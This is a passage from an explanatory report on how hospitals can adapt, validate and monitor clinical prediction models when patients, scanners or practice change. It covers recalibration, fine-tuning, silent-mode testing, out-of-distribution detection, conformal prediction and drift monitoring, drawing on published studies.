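If the disease has become rarer or more common but looks the same as before, a hospital can estimate the new prevalence from the share of patients the model flags:

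new prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and at the new hospital it flags 13.5% of everyone. The estimated prevalence is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%, and the odds formula for label shift can then correct each patient's risk. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from about 2% to 8%.

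The estimate is wrong if the images have changed too. If a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate to 15% while prevalence stays at 5%, the model flags 18.25% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 11.8%.

After a scanner change, a hospital can instead align the new scores with the old ones, without knowing who has cancer. For example, a Mia threshold of 0.27 before the Scottish software upgrade was equivalent to 0.43 after it. If 13% of women scored above 0.27 before the upgrade and 13% score above 0.43 now, staff can treat a new score of 0.43 as an old score of 0.27, and match every other percentile the same way.

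Aligning the scores from a new machine with those from the old one assumes that both machines scan the same kind of patients. Suppose 1% of women at a screening centre have cancer, compared with 10% at a clinic for women with symptoms. If the hospital aligns the clinic's scores so that the system recalls 5% of women in both places, the system will miss at least half of the clinic's cancers. Alignment also can't restore information lost to blurring in the new machine's images.

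*Test-time adaptation* changes the network itself while it is in use. A simple version replaces the averages stored in batch-normalisation layers with averages from the new hospital's images. This would correct the shift in the earlier example, where a new scanner raised all of a feature's values by 3.

Replacing the stored average with the new hospital's can cause errors if the average has changed for a medical reason. Suppose a feature averages 8 in healthy tissue and 12 in tumour. If half of the training images show tumour, the stored average is 10. At a hospital where only 10% do, the average is 8.4. Subtracting 8.4 instead of 10 raises every normalised value by 1.6, which moves healthy tissue closer to the values the network learned for tumour, even though neither the tissue nor the scanner has changed.

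Other versions adjust the network's weights until its predictions on the new images become more confident. This treats the network's own predictions as labels. If a new scanner causes the network to give some healthy patients a 70% chance of disease, the adjustment may raise that to 90%, and the procedure uses no patient outcomes that could reveal the mistake.

All these methods also miss improvements in treatment, because patients' records and scores can look the same as before while fewer patients die.

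### A few hundred known outcomes

If the new hospital has some labeled data, the simplest correction is to move the alert threshold. To catch 85% of cases, staff rank the hospital's known cases by score and set the threshold at the value that 85% of them exceed. With only 30 known cases, the threshold's true sensitivity, the share of all cases it catches, could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

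Moving the threshold leaves the predicted risks wrong. *Recalibration* corrects them with

new log odds = a + b × (old log odds)

An intercept-only correction keeps the slope b at 1 and multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Refitting both the intercept and b also corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close together. The table shows 500 invented patients at a new hospital.

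| Predicted risk | Patients | Events predicted | Events observed | Risk with new intercept | Risk with new intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 40 | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 20 | 37% | 25% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 10 | 84% | 50% |

The model predicts 98 events, but 70 occur. Changing only the intercept (a = −0.55) lowers the predicted total to 70, but makes the risk for the largest group wrong when it had been correct. Changing both the intercept and the slope (a = −1.10, b = 0.5) gives the correct risk for all three groups. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% has odds of 9. Halving the log odds takes the square root of the odds, giving 3, and subtracting 1.10 from the log odds then divides the odds by 3. The new odds are 1, a risk of 50%. Real data would not fit this exactly, and a hospital should check the result on patients it did not use for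 the correction.

Different models need different corrections. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 outside patients. The AUROC held at 0.72 and the calibration slope was 1.13, but the predicted odds were about 2.8 times too high, so a new intercept would remove most of the error. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* warns that a new intercept is typically not enough for a model built on a small sample, because the model is probably overfitted.

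Recalibration can also produce correct risks that are of little use. In *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer*, a published model had a calibration slope of 0.57 and a c-statistic of 0.62 in 348 patients. Recalibration made the predicted risks agree with the outcomes, but the risks ranged only from about 12% to 31%, and the c-statistic stayed at 0.62. Refitting all the coefficients on local data was no better, apparently because the six inputs could not predict the outcome much more accurately at that hospital.

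*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) compares how well these corrections work with different numbers of labels. Its data come from surveys of American school students in different years, so the shift is over time, not between hospitals. A regression fitted to answers from 2015 ranked students by risk equally well in four later surveys, but overestimated the risk in three of them.

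Refitting the whole regression on 250 labels, only 19 to 27 of which were reported suicide attempts, lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. With 1,000 labels, fitting only a new intercept brought calibration within the researchers' limits in 76% to 88% of repetitions, depending on the year, compared with 66% to 84% for a new intercept and slope and 22% to 70% for a full refit. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it mainly added random error.

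These surveys favored the simplest correction, because the slope stayed close to 1 throughout. The refit also used none of the 2015 data. But *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* likewise found that refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

### Retraining at four British hospital trusts

With more labels, developers can *fine-tune* a network, which means continuing to train it on local patients' data, starting from its existing weights. They usually change the weights in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it learned before, and in a deep network they may adjust only the last few layers.

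In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared several of these options at the same hospitals. They trained a small neural network for each of four hospital trusts to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs, then tested each network at the other three trusts. Fine-tuning used half of the receiving trust's training data. The results for imported networks are averages.

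| Trust | COVID-19 cases in local training data | AUROC, imported | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, local model | Sensitivity, imported | Sensitivity, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 556 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% |
| Portsmouth | 1,182 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% |
| Birmingham | 255 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% |
| Bedfordshire | 85 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% |

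Fine-tuning raised the AUROC by 0.02 at most. Moving the threshold made a bigger practical difference. In Portsmouth, for example, it caught another 12 of every 100 COVID-19 patients but also caused more false alarms. The Bedfordshire test had only 29 cases, too few to rank the methods reliably.

Yang and colleagues also rescaled every input to the imported networks using the receiving trust's own average and spread, and filled in missing values with its medians. Rescaling removes errors such as an assay that reads too high, so a network used with its original scaling might have performed worse. It could also hide a real difference if one trust's patients were sicker on average.

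A hospital can use these options in sequence. Yang and colleagues point out that an unchanged model is available before the hospital has seen any cases of a new disease, and that staff can adjust or fine-tune it as cases accumulate.

Yang's team used neural networks because they considered fine-tuning impractical for boosted trees. But Zhang, Xue and colleagues adapted boosted trees that predict kidney injury in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022), using records of 141,696 patients at one Kansas hospital. They started with a model trained on data from 2010 and 2011. For each later year, they updated that model with the year's data, trained another model on that year alone, and combined the two predictions with a logistic regression.

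A new model trained on a quarter of a year's data, roughly 3,300 to 4,100 patients, predicted kidney injury of any severity worse than the unchanged old model through 2014, and better from 2015. For the most severe injuries, the new model did worse through 2014 even when trained on half of the year's data. The number of cases matters more than the number of patients. Only about 1% of patients had such an injury, so a quarter of the 2012 training data contained about 34 cases.

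The combined model scored highest throughout, with a typical gain in AUROC of 0.02 to 0.04. The exact figures are doubtful because two of the results conflict. With all the training data, Zhang and colleagues report that the new model beat the old one, but they also give the combined model a larger average lead over the new model than over the old one, which would mean the old model scored higher.

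### How many local patients make imported data unnecessary?

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care in Dresden. They trained some models on Dresden patients alone and others on the same patients plus 55,832 from the Boston database MIMIC-IV, and looked for the point where the Boston data stopped helping.

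| Model | Dresden patients needed | Approximate deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 29 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,250 | 71 |
| XGBoost | 4,250 | 242 |

An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so it is more flexible than a regression but simpler than XGBoost. The deaths are calculated from Dresden's rate of 5.7%.

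These numbers are much lower than those in the previous section, where Londschien's team found that outside data were worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for most databases. One reason may be that Bohlen and colleagues simply pooled the data, so 500 Dresden patients made up less than 1% of the total. The two hospitals also seem to have recorded oxygen differently for patients who weren't on a ventilator. A low oxygen setting was associated with more deaths in the Boston data but fewer in the Dresden data, so the model learned a link from the pooled data that was wrong for Dresden. A method that gives local patients more weight, as the Kansas model did, could keep outside data useful as the number of local patients grows.

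Local data also did better in other comparisons, though not at every hospital. *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions* tested eight ways of choosing training data for predicting COVID-19 deaths at 18 Brazilian hospitals. Training only on a hospital's own patients worked best at 11 of the 18, even though the hospitals averaged only 471 patients each. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a pooled model matched the local models at two Dutch hospitals, but at Amsterdam University Medical Center its AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.765 for the local model.

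### Should models travel at all?

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, thinks hospitals are often wrong to ask for a model that works everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he accepts that a model based purely on biology should do so. But readmission also depends on how a hospital admits, tests and discharges patients, so he would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He groups sepsis and mortality models with readmission models. He proposes that hospitals share "recipes", the steps for training and testing a model, and that each hospital train its own. He thinks vendors prefer a single model because it's cheaper to build once and sell many times.

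The results from Dresden and Brazil support him where there is enough local data. His distinction between biology and operations is less convincing. His example of a biological model is a formula for cardiovascular risk, but the cardiovascular models that Gulati's team tested on trial patients were badly calibrated. Even a creatinine value depends on the assay used to measure it. Biological models may therefore still need local recalibration.

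Small hospitals often can't follow the published guidelines for recalibrating a model. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission score in a Tennessee network with one large urban hospital and two mostly rural ones. They calculated how many patients each hospital would need just to recalibrate the score that way.

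| Hospital | Patients needed | Patients available per year |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| First rural | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second rural | 15,299 | 905 |

Recalibrating with the few local patients brought the rural hospitals' predictions closer to the truth on average, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling all three hospitals' patients gave nearly the same results as using the urban hospital's correction, because that hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the patients.

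Ma's team got good results with about 2,000 labels, far fewer than these guidelines require. The difference is probably partly due to the readmission score, which had a c-statistic of only 0.56 to 0.68. When predicted risks lie close together, it takes many patients to estimate the slope, though fewer to estimate a new intercept.

Brown and colleagues proposed making up for scarce local data with artificial patients from a generative model, and tested this on a separate intensive-care database. The evidence is weak. For the one group of southern hospitals that was short of data, adding artificial patients gave better calibration than using the local data alone, but using the main hospitals' correction unchanged worked even better. Copying existing patients adds no new information. Small hospitals may also lack the computers and technical staff for such methods, and some do not belong to a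 network that could do the work for them.

Hospitals could share a correction across a region, but nobody has settled how large the region should be. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. The right area also depends on the model. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, the calibration slope of a breast cancer model tested in eight countries had a 95% prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.58, so one correction for all eight would have suited some countries badly.

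Training a new model only on local data also discards the information gained from earlier patients. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* raises this objection for hospitals with few resources. Simple recalibration improved existing models there, but not enough to meet the researchers' targets.

Shah says hospitals should at least test every model they buy or build. Brown and colleagues point out that the sample-size guidelines also apply to testing, so a hospital too small to recalibrate a model may also be too small to measure how wrong its predictions are.

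## How can a hospital tell whether a model works there, and when it stops working?

A hospital has to test a model on its own patients, because results vary so much between hospitals, and repeat the test because its patients and routines change. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all. Patients and ways of measuring inputs and outcomes differ between places and change over time, so a good result applies to one setting in one period. They write that even good recent results from dozens of varied locations would not guarantee that a model works at the next one.

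They also object to two common criteria for validation. Researchers sometimes call a model validated if its c-statistic at a new hospital exceeds a fixed value such as 0.7, or if the new confidence interval includes the original c-statistic. The second criterion is easier to meet in a small study because the confidence interval is wider. With 20 cases among 500 patients, a c-statistic of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.85, so a model with an original c-statistic of 0.84 would pass.

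A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 to 200 cases, meaning patients who have the event. If 2% of patients have it, that takes 5,000 to 10,000 patients. The estimate is still rough, because a model that flags 80 of 100 cases could have a true sensitivity of about 72% to 88%.

### Repeated local tests

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that every hospital test a model before using it and then again at intervals. The proposal copies the routine of software companies, which monitor and retrain their models continuously. The hospital first tests the model on its past records. It then runs the model in *silent mode*, scoring current patients without showing staff the scores, and later compares the scores with what happened to those patients.

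Silent mode can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. A hospital database may file a lactate result under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. In a test on past records, the model would use that result an hour before a live model could have it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends silent testing to check the data and the fit with daily work as well as the accuracy. Hospitals can also use silent mode to set the alert threshold, which for the Epic sepsis model differed widely even between hospitals that had tuned it.

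Youssef and colleagues argue their case but don't test it. Their strongest point is that a model's usefulness depends on what local staff do with its output, which no study at another hospital can measure. But a local test, like internal validation, can miss a shortcut that works at that hospital. If the hospital later replaced a machine and the shortcut stopped working, a repeated test would expose it, but only after the model had misread some patients' films. A test at another hospital might have found the shortcut before anyone used the model, so there is good reason to do both tests.

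### Does the best model at home stay the best?

A hospital choosing between several models often has only their developers' test results. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined whether such results predict performance elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, tested each on data from its training source and on data from a different source, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On several datasets the points fell close to a straight line:

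probit(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a · probit(accuracy at home) + b

The *probit* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, the probit of a model's accuracy is 0.5 lower elsewhere than at home. A model with 95% accuracy at home then has 87% elsewhere, and one with 90% at home has 78%. Both lose accuracy, but the model that is more accurate at home is also more accurate elsewhere.

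For everyday photographs, the line explained more than 99% of the variation when researchers rebuilt the test set using the original method. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, a change more like moving a model to another hospital, it explained 88% of the variation among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch.

The only medical dataset in the study, the lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, was an exception. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, but pretraining on everyday photographs didn't bring accuracy at the new hospital into line with accuracy at the training hospitals.

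Chest X-rays look more predictable. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranked six pretrained models by how well they recognised pneumonia on home data, then compared that ranking with the one on a Spanish dataset. With a small classifier fitted to each model's features, the rank correlation was 1 when the home test set had 7,506 images, and 0.83 when it had 954 images from another source. Cutting the first test set to 50 images lowered the average correlation to 0.61, so ranking models by home accuracy requires a large home test set.

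They also tried a method called SUDO, which needs images from the new hospital but no diagnoses. It sorts the new films into groups by predicted risk. For each group, it trains one small classifier as if every film were healthy and another as if every film showed pneumonia, then tests both on films with known diagnoses. If one classifier does much better than the other, the group consists mostly of one kind of patient, so the model has separated sick from healthy. SUDO gave a rank correlation of 0.94 for each of the three training sources, which with six models means that two adjacent models were swapped in the ranking. The researchers made the test easier by first adjusting the share of pneumonia films in the Spanish data to match the training source, which requires diagnoses that a new hospital lacks. They say the method doesn't need this adjustment. Even a perfect ranking would not show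 whether the best of the six models is good enough to use.

### The best model on average

A model can have the best overall score at a new hospital and still be a poor choice for most patients there. Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays.

| X-rays at the new hospital | Model A (90% accurate at home) | Model B (80% accurate at home) |
|---|---|---|
| 750 of one kind | 70% | 74% |
| 250 of another kind | 90% | 50% |
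| All 1,000 | 75% | 68% |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used a method they call OODSelect to search for such groups in real data (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). They trained 1,800 networks to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using four collections, and tested them on 71,433 films from a fifth. Networks that were more accurate on the original four collections were also more accurate on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for the set of films with the lowest correlation. For a set of 55,000 films, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so networks that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate on those films.

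The same search on the lymph-node slides found a negative correlation for about 25% of the images from one new hospital and 40% of those from another. Marzyeh Ghassemi summarises the results in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' own department, MIT EECS: the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

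That wording overstates the measurements. The researchers calculated a correlation across hundreds of networks and counted any value below −0.3, which doesn't require the best network to come last. A correlation also measures how consistent a tendency is, not how large. In the invented example, model A is only four points worse on the larger group. The 6% comes from sketches of everyday objects, so the medical range is 25% to about 75%.

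A search through so many films might always find some set with the wanted pattern, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the films with some networks and measured the correlation with others. It stayed negative even when the two groups of networks had different designs, though it was weaker. Random sets of films kept the positive trend, and the films that most networks got wrong had a correlation near zero, so mislabelled or very difficult films don't explain the result. Because the check used new networks but the same films, it doesn't show that a similar share of next year's patients would be affected.

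A hospital would also struggle to recognise the affected patients. Normal films made up 39% of the selected set and 38% of the whole collection. One category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs) was more common in the selected set, at 68% against 61%. A hospital should therefore compare models separately within each diagnosis and type of patient. This multiplies the number of patients required, since ten groups of 100 cases each take 1,000 cases.

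### Warnings about a single patient

Staff may also want to know whether to trust a prediction for the patient in front of them. An *out-of-distribution detector* is a second program that measures how unlike the training patients a new patient is. A classic measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, D, which takes account of how inputs vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the patient's record, μ is the average training record and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. Suppose weight and waist size have a correlation of 0.9. A patient two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1, which is unremarkable. A patient two above average in weight and two below in waist size has a distance of 8.9. Neither value is unusual by itself, but the combination is, so the record may contain a typing error.

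When a model has many inputs, one dangerous value may not raise D² enough to trigger an alarm. For 100 independent inputs that follow bell curves, D² averages 100 and exceeds 124 in only 5% of patients. A patient whose potassium is four standard deviations from the mean, but who is otherwise typical, has a D² of about 115, so an alarm set at 124 would not go off.

Other detectors are classifiers trained to distinguish development patients from new ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that the usual linear version misses complicated differences. For example, if the development patients were all between 40 and 70 and the new hospital also treats people in their twenties and nineties, a linear score can only rise or fall with age, so it can't flag both groups. This is one reason they prefer the autoencoder, the network that compresses and rebuilds each record. The autoencoder also needs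 only the development data for training, so a developer could supply one with the model, and hospitals could check their patients without seeing the original records. If the model's accuracy falls steeply as patients become less similar to the development data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise flagging the dissimilar ones.

If a detector's threshold is set so that 5% of training patients exceed it, the detector will flag about 5% of similar new patients, but the threshold doesn't guarantee what share of unfamiliar patients it will catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are truly unfamiliar and the detector finds six of them. It also flags about 50 ordinary patients, so roughly one flag in nine is correct. The detector measures how much patients differ from the training data, not whether the difference is harmful. It may therefore flag a harmless change of image format and, like the label-free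 corrections in the previous section, miss an improvement in treatment.

The choice of detector matters, but in 2021 there was little guidance on how to make it. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, proposed tests for choosing a detector to suit a particular dataset and illustrated them on health records. In a simple test of this kind, a hospital could train a detector on records that exclude dialysis patients, then count how many dialysis patients it flags.

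*Uncertainty scores* come from the prediction model itself. The simplest is the predicted probability, which is most uncertain at 50%. Another comes from training several networks with different random seeds and measuring how much their predictions differ. Networks that have learned different features, as in the earlier example of underspecification, may give different predictions at a new hospital, which is a warning sign. But if they have all learned the same shortcut, their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

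Hospitals can use these confidence scores to send uncertain cases to a doctor. This fails if a model is confidently wrong, as the blood-cell classifiers were on images from other laboratories. A rule that refers patients only when confidence is below 80% would miss many wrong answers given with 90% confidence.

### A guarantee with a condition

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into a range or a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts length of stay and a hospital wants ranges that are right at least 90% of the time. It applies the model to n patients who weren't used for training and whose stays are known, and sorts the errors by size. It then picks the error with rank

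k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

With 99 patients, that is the 90th smallest error. If it is 3 days, the range for every new patient is the prediction plus or minus 3 days.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, that patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true for any model, though a bad model's ranges will be wide.

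The argument fails when the new patient comes from a different source. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and are twice as spread out at another hospital. The range of plus or minus 3 days then contains the true length of stay for only 59% of patients, though it is still labeled a 90% range.

Even without shift, the guarantee is an average over all patients. If 50 of 1,000 people have a disease, a method that is wrong about all 50 and right about everyone else is still right 95% of the time. A hospital can prevent this by choosing one cut-off from sick patients and another from healthy ones. The guarantee then applies to each group separately, and it still holds under label shift, which changes only the size of the groups. For covariate shift, the hospital can apply the importance weights from the previous section to the sorted errors, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the weights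 are. Neither method maintains the guarantee after a change in treatment. The hospital can restore it with a new set of local patients whose outcomes are known, but only until the next change.

### Watching inputs

Once a model is in use, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' outcomes. Inputs are available immediately, but most changes in them are harmless. Suppose the average age of patients rises from 65.0 to 65.3, with a standard deviation of 15 years. With 50,000 patients in each period, the change would be statistically significant. But if the model adds 0.04 to the log odds for each year of age, the change would raise a 10% risk only to 10.1%. A hospital that tests 200 inputs every week at the usual 5% level should also expect about ten false alarms a week even if nothing has changed.

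Missing and late inputs seem more useful to watch. *Validation is not enough* linked them to worse calibration. The study followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months of live use in a large healthcare organisation, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. The table gives the AUROC and the calibration slope before use, in the first six months and afterwards.

| System | Typical wait for outcomes | AUROC | Calibration slope |
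|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome, from scans | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the AUROC hardly changed for six months while the slope clearly fell, so staff who watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The system that used scans lost more of its ranking ability.

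In the ward and sepsis systems, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, lab results still pending when the model ran, and forms that nurses or doctors had not yet completed. Across the four systems, indicators of missing and late data explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for indicators of the patient population.

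This supports using a cheap alarm that counts missing and late inputs. But the study covered only four systems from one organisation and anonymised them, so outsiders can't examine what happened. It also found that missing data rose before or alongside the loss of calibration, and when the two happen together, the alarm gives no advance warning.

### Watching scores and outcomes

A change in the model's scores matters more directly than a change in one input, because the scores combine all the inputs as the model uses them. The share of patients above the alert threshold is easy to count, and a jump in this share exposed the effect of the Scottish mammography upgrade. But the alert rate can also rise because more patients are ill, so a higher rate alone doesn't show that the model is faulty. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based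 Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, mention a hospital that shut down its sepsis model after alerts more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. The alert rate can also stay constant while a model gets worse, for example if it misses five more real cases and raises five more false alarms.

Their own study looked for real harm. They built models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury for two German hospitals, with about 190,000 and 181,000 hospital cases, and tested them on later years up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. The researchers then calculated the *net benefit*, which weighs correct alerts against false ones:

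net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which staff would act. With t = 10%, a false alert subtracts one ninth of what a true alert adds. If 1,000 patients produce 30 true alerts and 90 false ones, the net benefit is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, the same as for 20 true alerts and no false ones. Net benefit did not change significantly over the years for any of the models, so the shift in calibration was a warning sign but did no measurable harm.

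That is possible because an error in predicted risk changes an alert only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 30% gets an alert even if the model predicts 40%. The finding is weaker for the rarer conditions, because only 1% to 2% of cases had delirium or sepsis and the statistical test could have missed a real decline. The models also ran on stored records, which already contain results that would arrive late in live use. Still, the same group reports that its models' average AUROC had been only 0.6 percentage points lower in live use than on past records.

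Outcomes are the only direct evidence that predictions have become wrong, and they accumulate slowly. Suppose a model predicts 10 deaths a month and the true number has fallen to 7. If the model were still right, chance alone would produce 7 or fewer deaths in about one month in five. After six months, there would be about 42 deaths against 60 predicted, and chance would produce a total that low only about one time in a hundred. Checking every month also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

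Early outcomes can also mislead. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the hospital knows after ten days who has died, but not who will survive the month. An analyst who included only patients whose outcome was known by then would find that all of them had died. The analyst has to wait until 30 days have passed for every patient in the group. The wait is longer in cancer screening, because women the system doesn't recall usually have no biopsy, and a missed tumour may take years to appear.

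### Predictions that prevent themselves

A working model's predictions can turn out wrong because staff act on them. If staff treat the patients it flags and the treatment helps, some of the predicted events never happen. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

Suppose a model correctly assigns a 40% risk to 100 patients and a 5% risk to another 900. Without alerts, 40 + 45 = 85 patients would have the event. The hospital sets an alert at 30%, and staff treat the first group, which prevents half of that group's events. Then 20 + 45 = 65 patients have the event. The model seems to overestimate risk, because it predicted 85 events and 65 occurred, and its AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.61. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that the model had deteriorated, although its alerts led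 to treatment that prevented 20 events.

Recalibrating the model on the new outcomes can then harm patients. The model now gives the first group a risk of 20%, which is below the alert threshold. The alerts stop, staff no longer treat these patients early, and the number who have the event rises back to 40.

Acting on a model's predictions can also make it look more accurate than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients the model predicts will die, those patients die and the model looks accurate. One of the systems in *Validation is not enough* predicts transfer to intensive care and sends high scores to the ward team. If a high score makes the team more likely to transfer a patient, the score helps cause the outcome it predicts. If the team's response instead prevents transfers, the calibration slope falls, as it did here. The share of patients transferred stayed at about 9%, which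 is some evidence against a large preventive effect, but the two effects could also have cancelled each other out.

A silent period avoids the problem while it lasts. Afterwards, a hospital could withhold the alert from a random sample of patients and compare them with the rest. This would measure what the alerts achieve, but doctors may reasonably refuse once they believe the alerts save lives. Recording which patients were treated because of an alert helps less, because those patients differ from the others in what the model measures. *From bedside to bench* warns that validating a tool already in use brings its own challenges.

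### Who has to check?

Published research gives hospitals few local results to rely on. *From bedside to bench* describes external validation as relatively rare in biomedical prediction research, and Youssef and colleagues say that researchers rarely study how useful models are after deployment. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, reports on a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, of which only 5% used real patient data and nearly half used medical exam-style questions. These counts cover only published studies, so they leave out any tests that hospitals ran without publishing the results.

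In the United States, hospitals are taking on more of the responsibility for checking that medical AI tools are safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 such tools. According to Handler, the agency signalled around the start of 2026 that it would loosen its oversight of some software that supports clinical decisions, leaving developers and health systems to do more of this checking.

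For products that the FDA does regulate as devices, a December 2022 law lets a company get future changes authorised in advance. The company submits a plan describing the changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application each time. This suits a model that needs regular retraining or local tuning, but it covers only changes the company foresaw, and it doesn't show a hospital when its own copy has begun to fail.

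Guidelines for researchers focus on the period before a model enters use. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report, and PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend TRIPOD-Cluster for studies with data from several centres. *Validation is not enough* says such frameworks have made studies much more transparent but offer limited guidance on detecting a decline in a model's performance during routine use, particularly when outcomes arrive late or the model's own alerts have influenced them.
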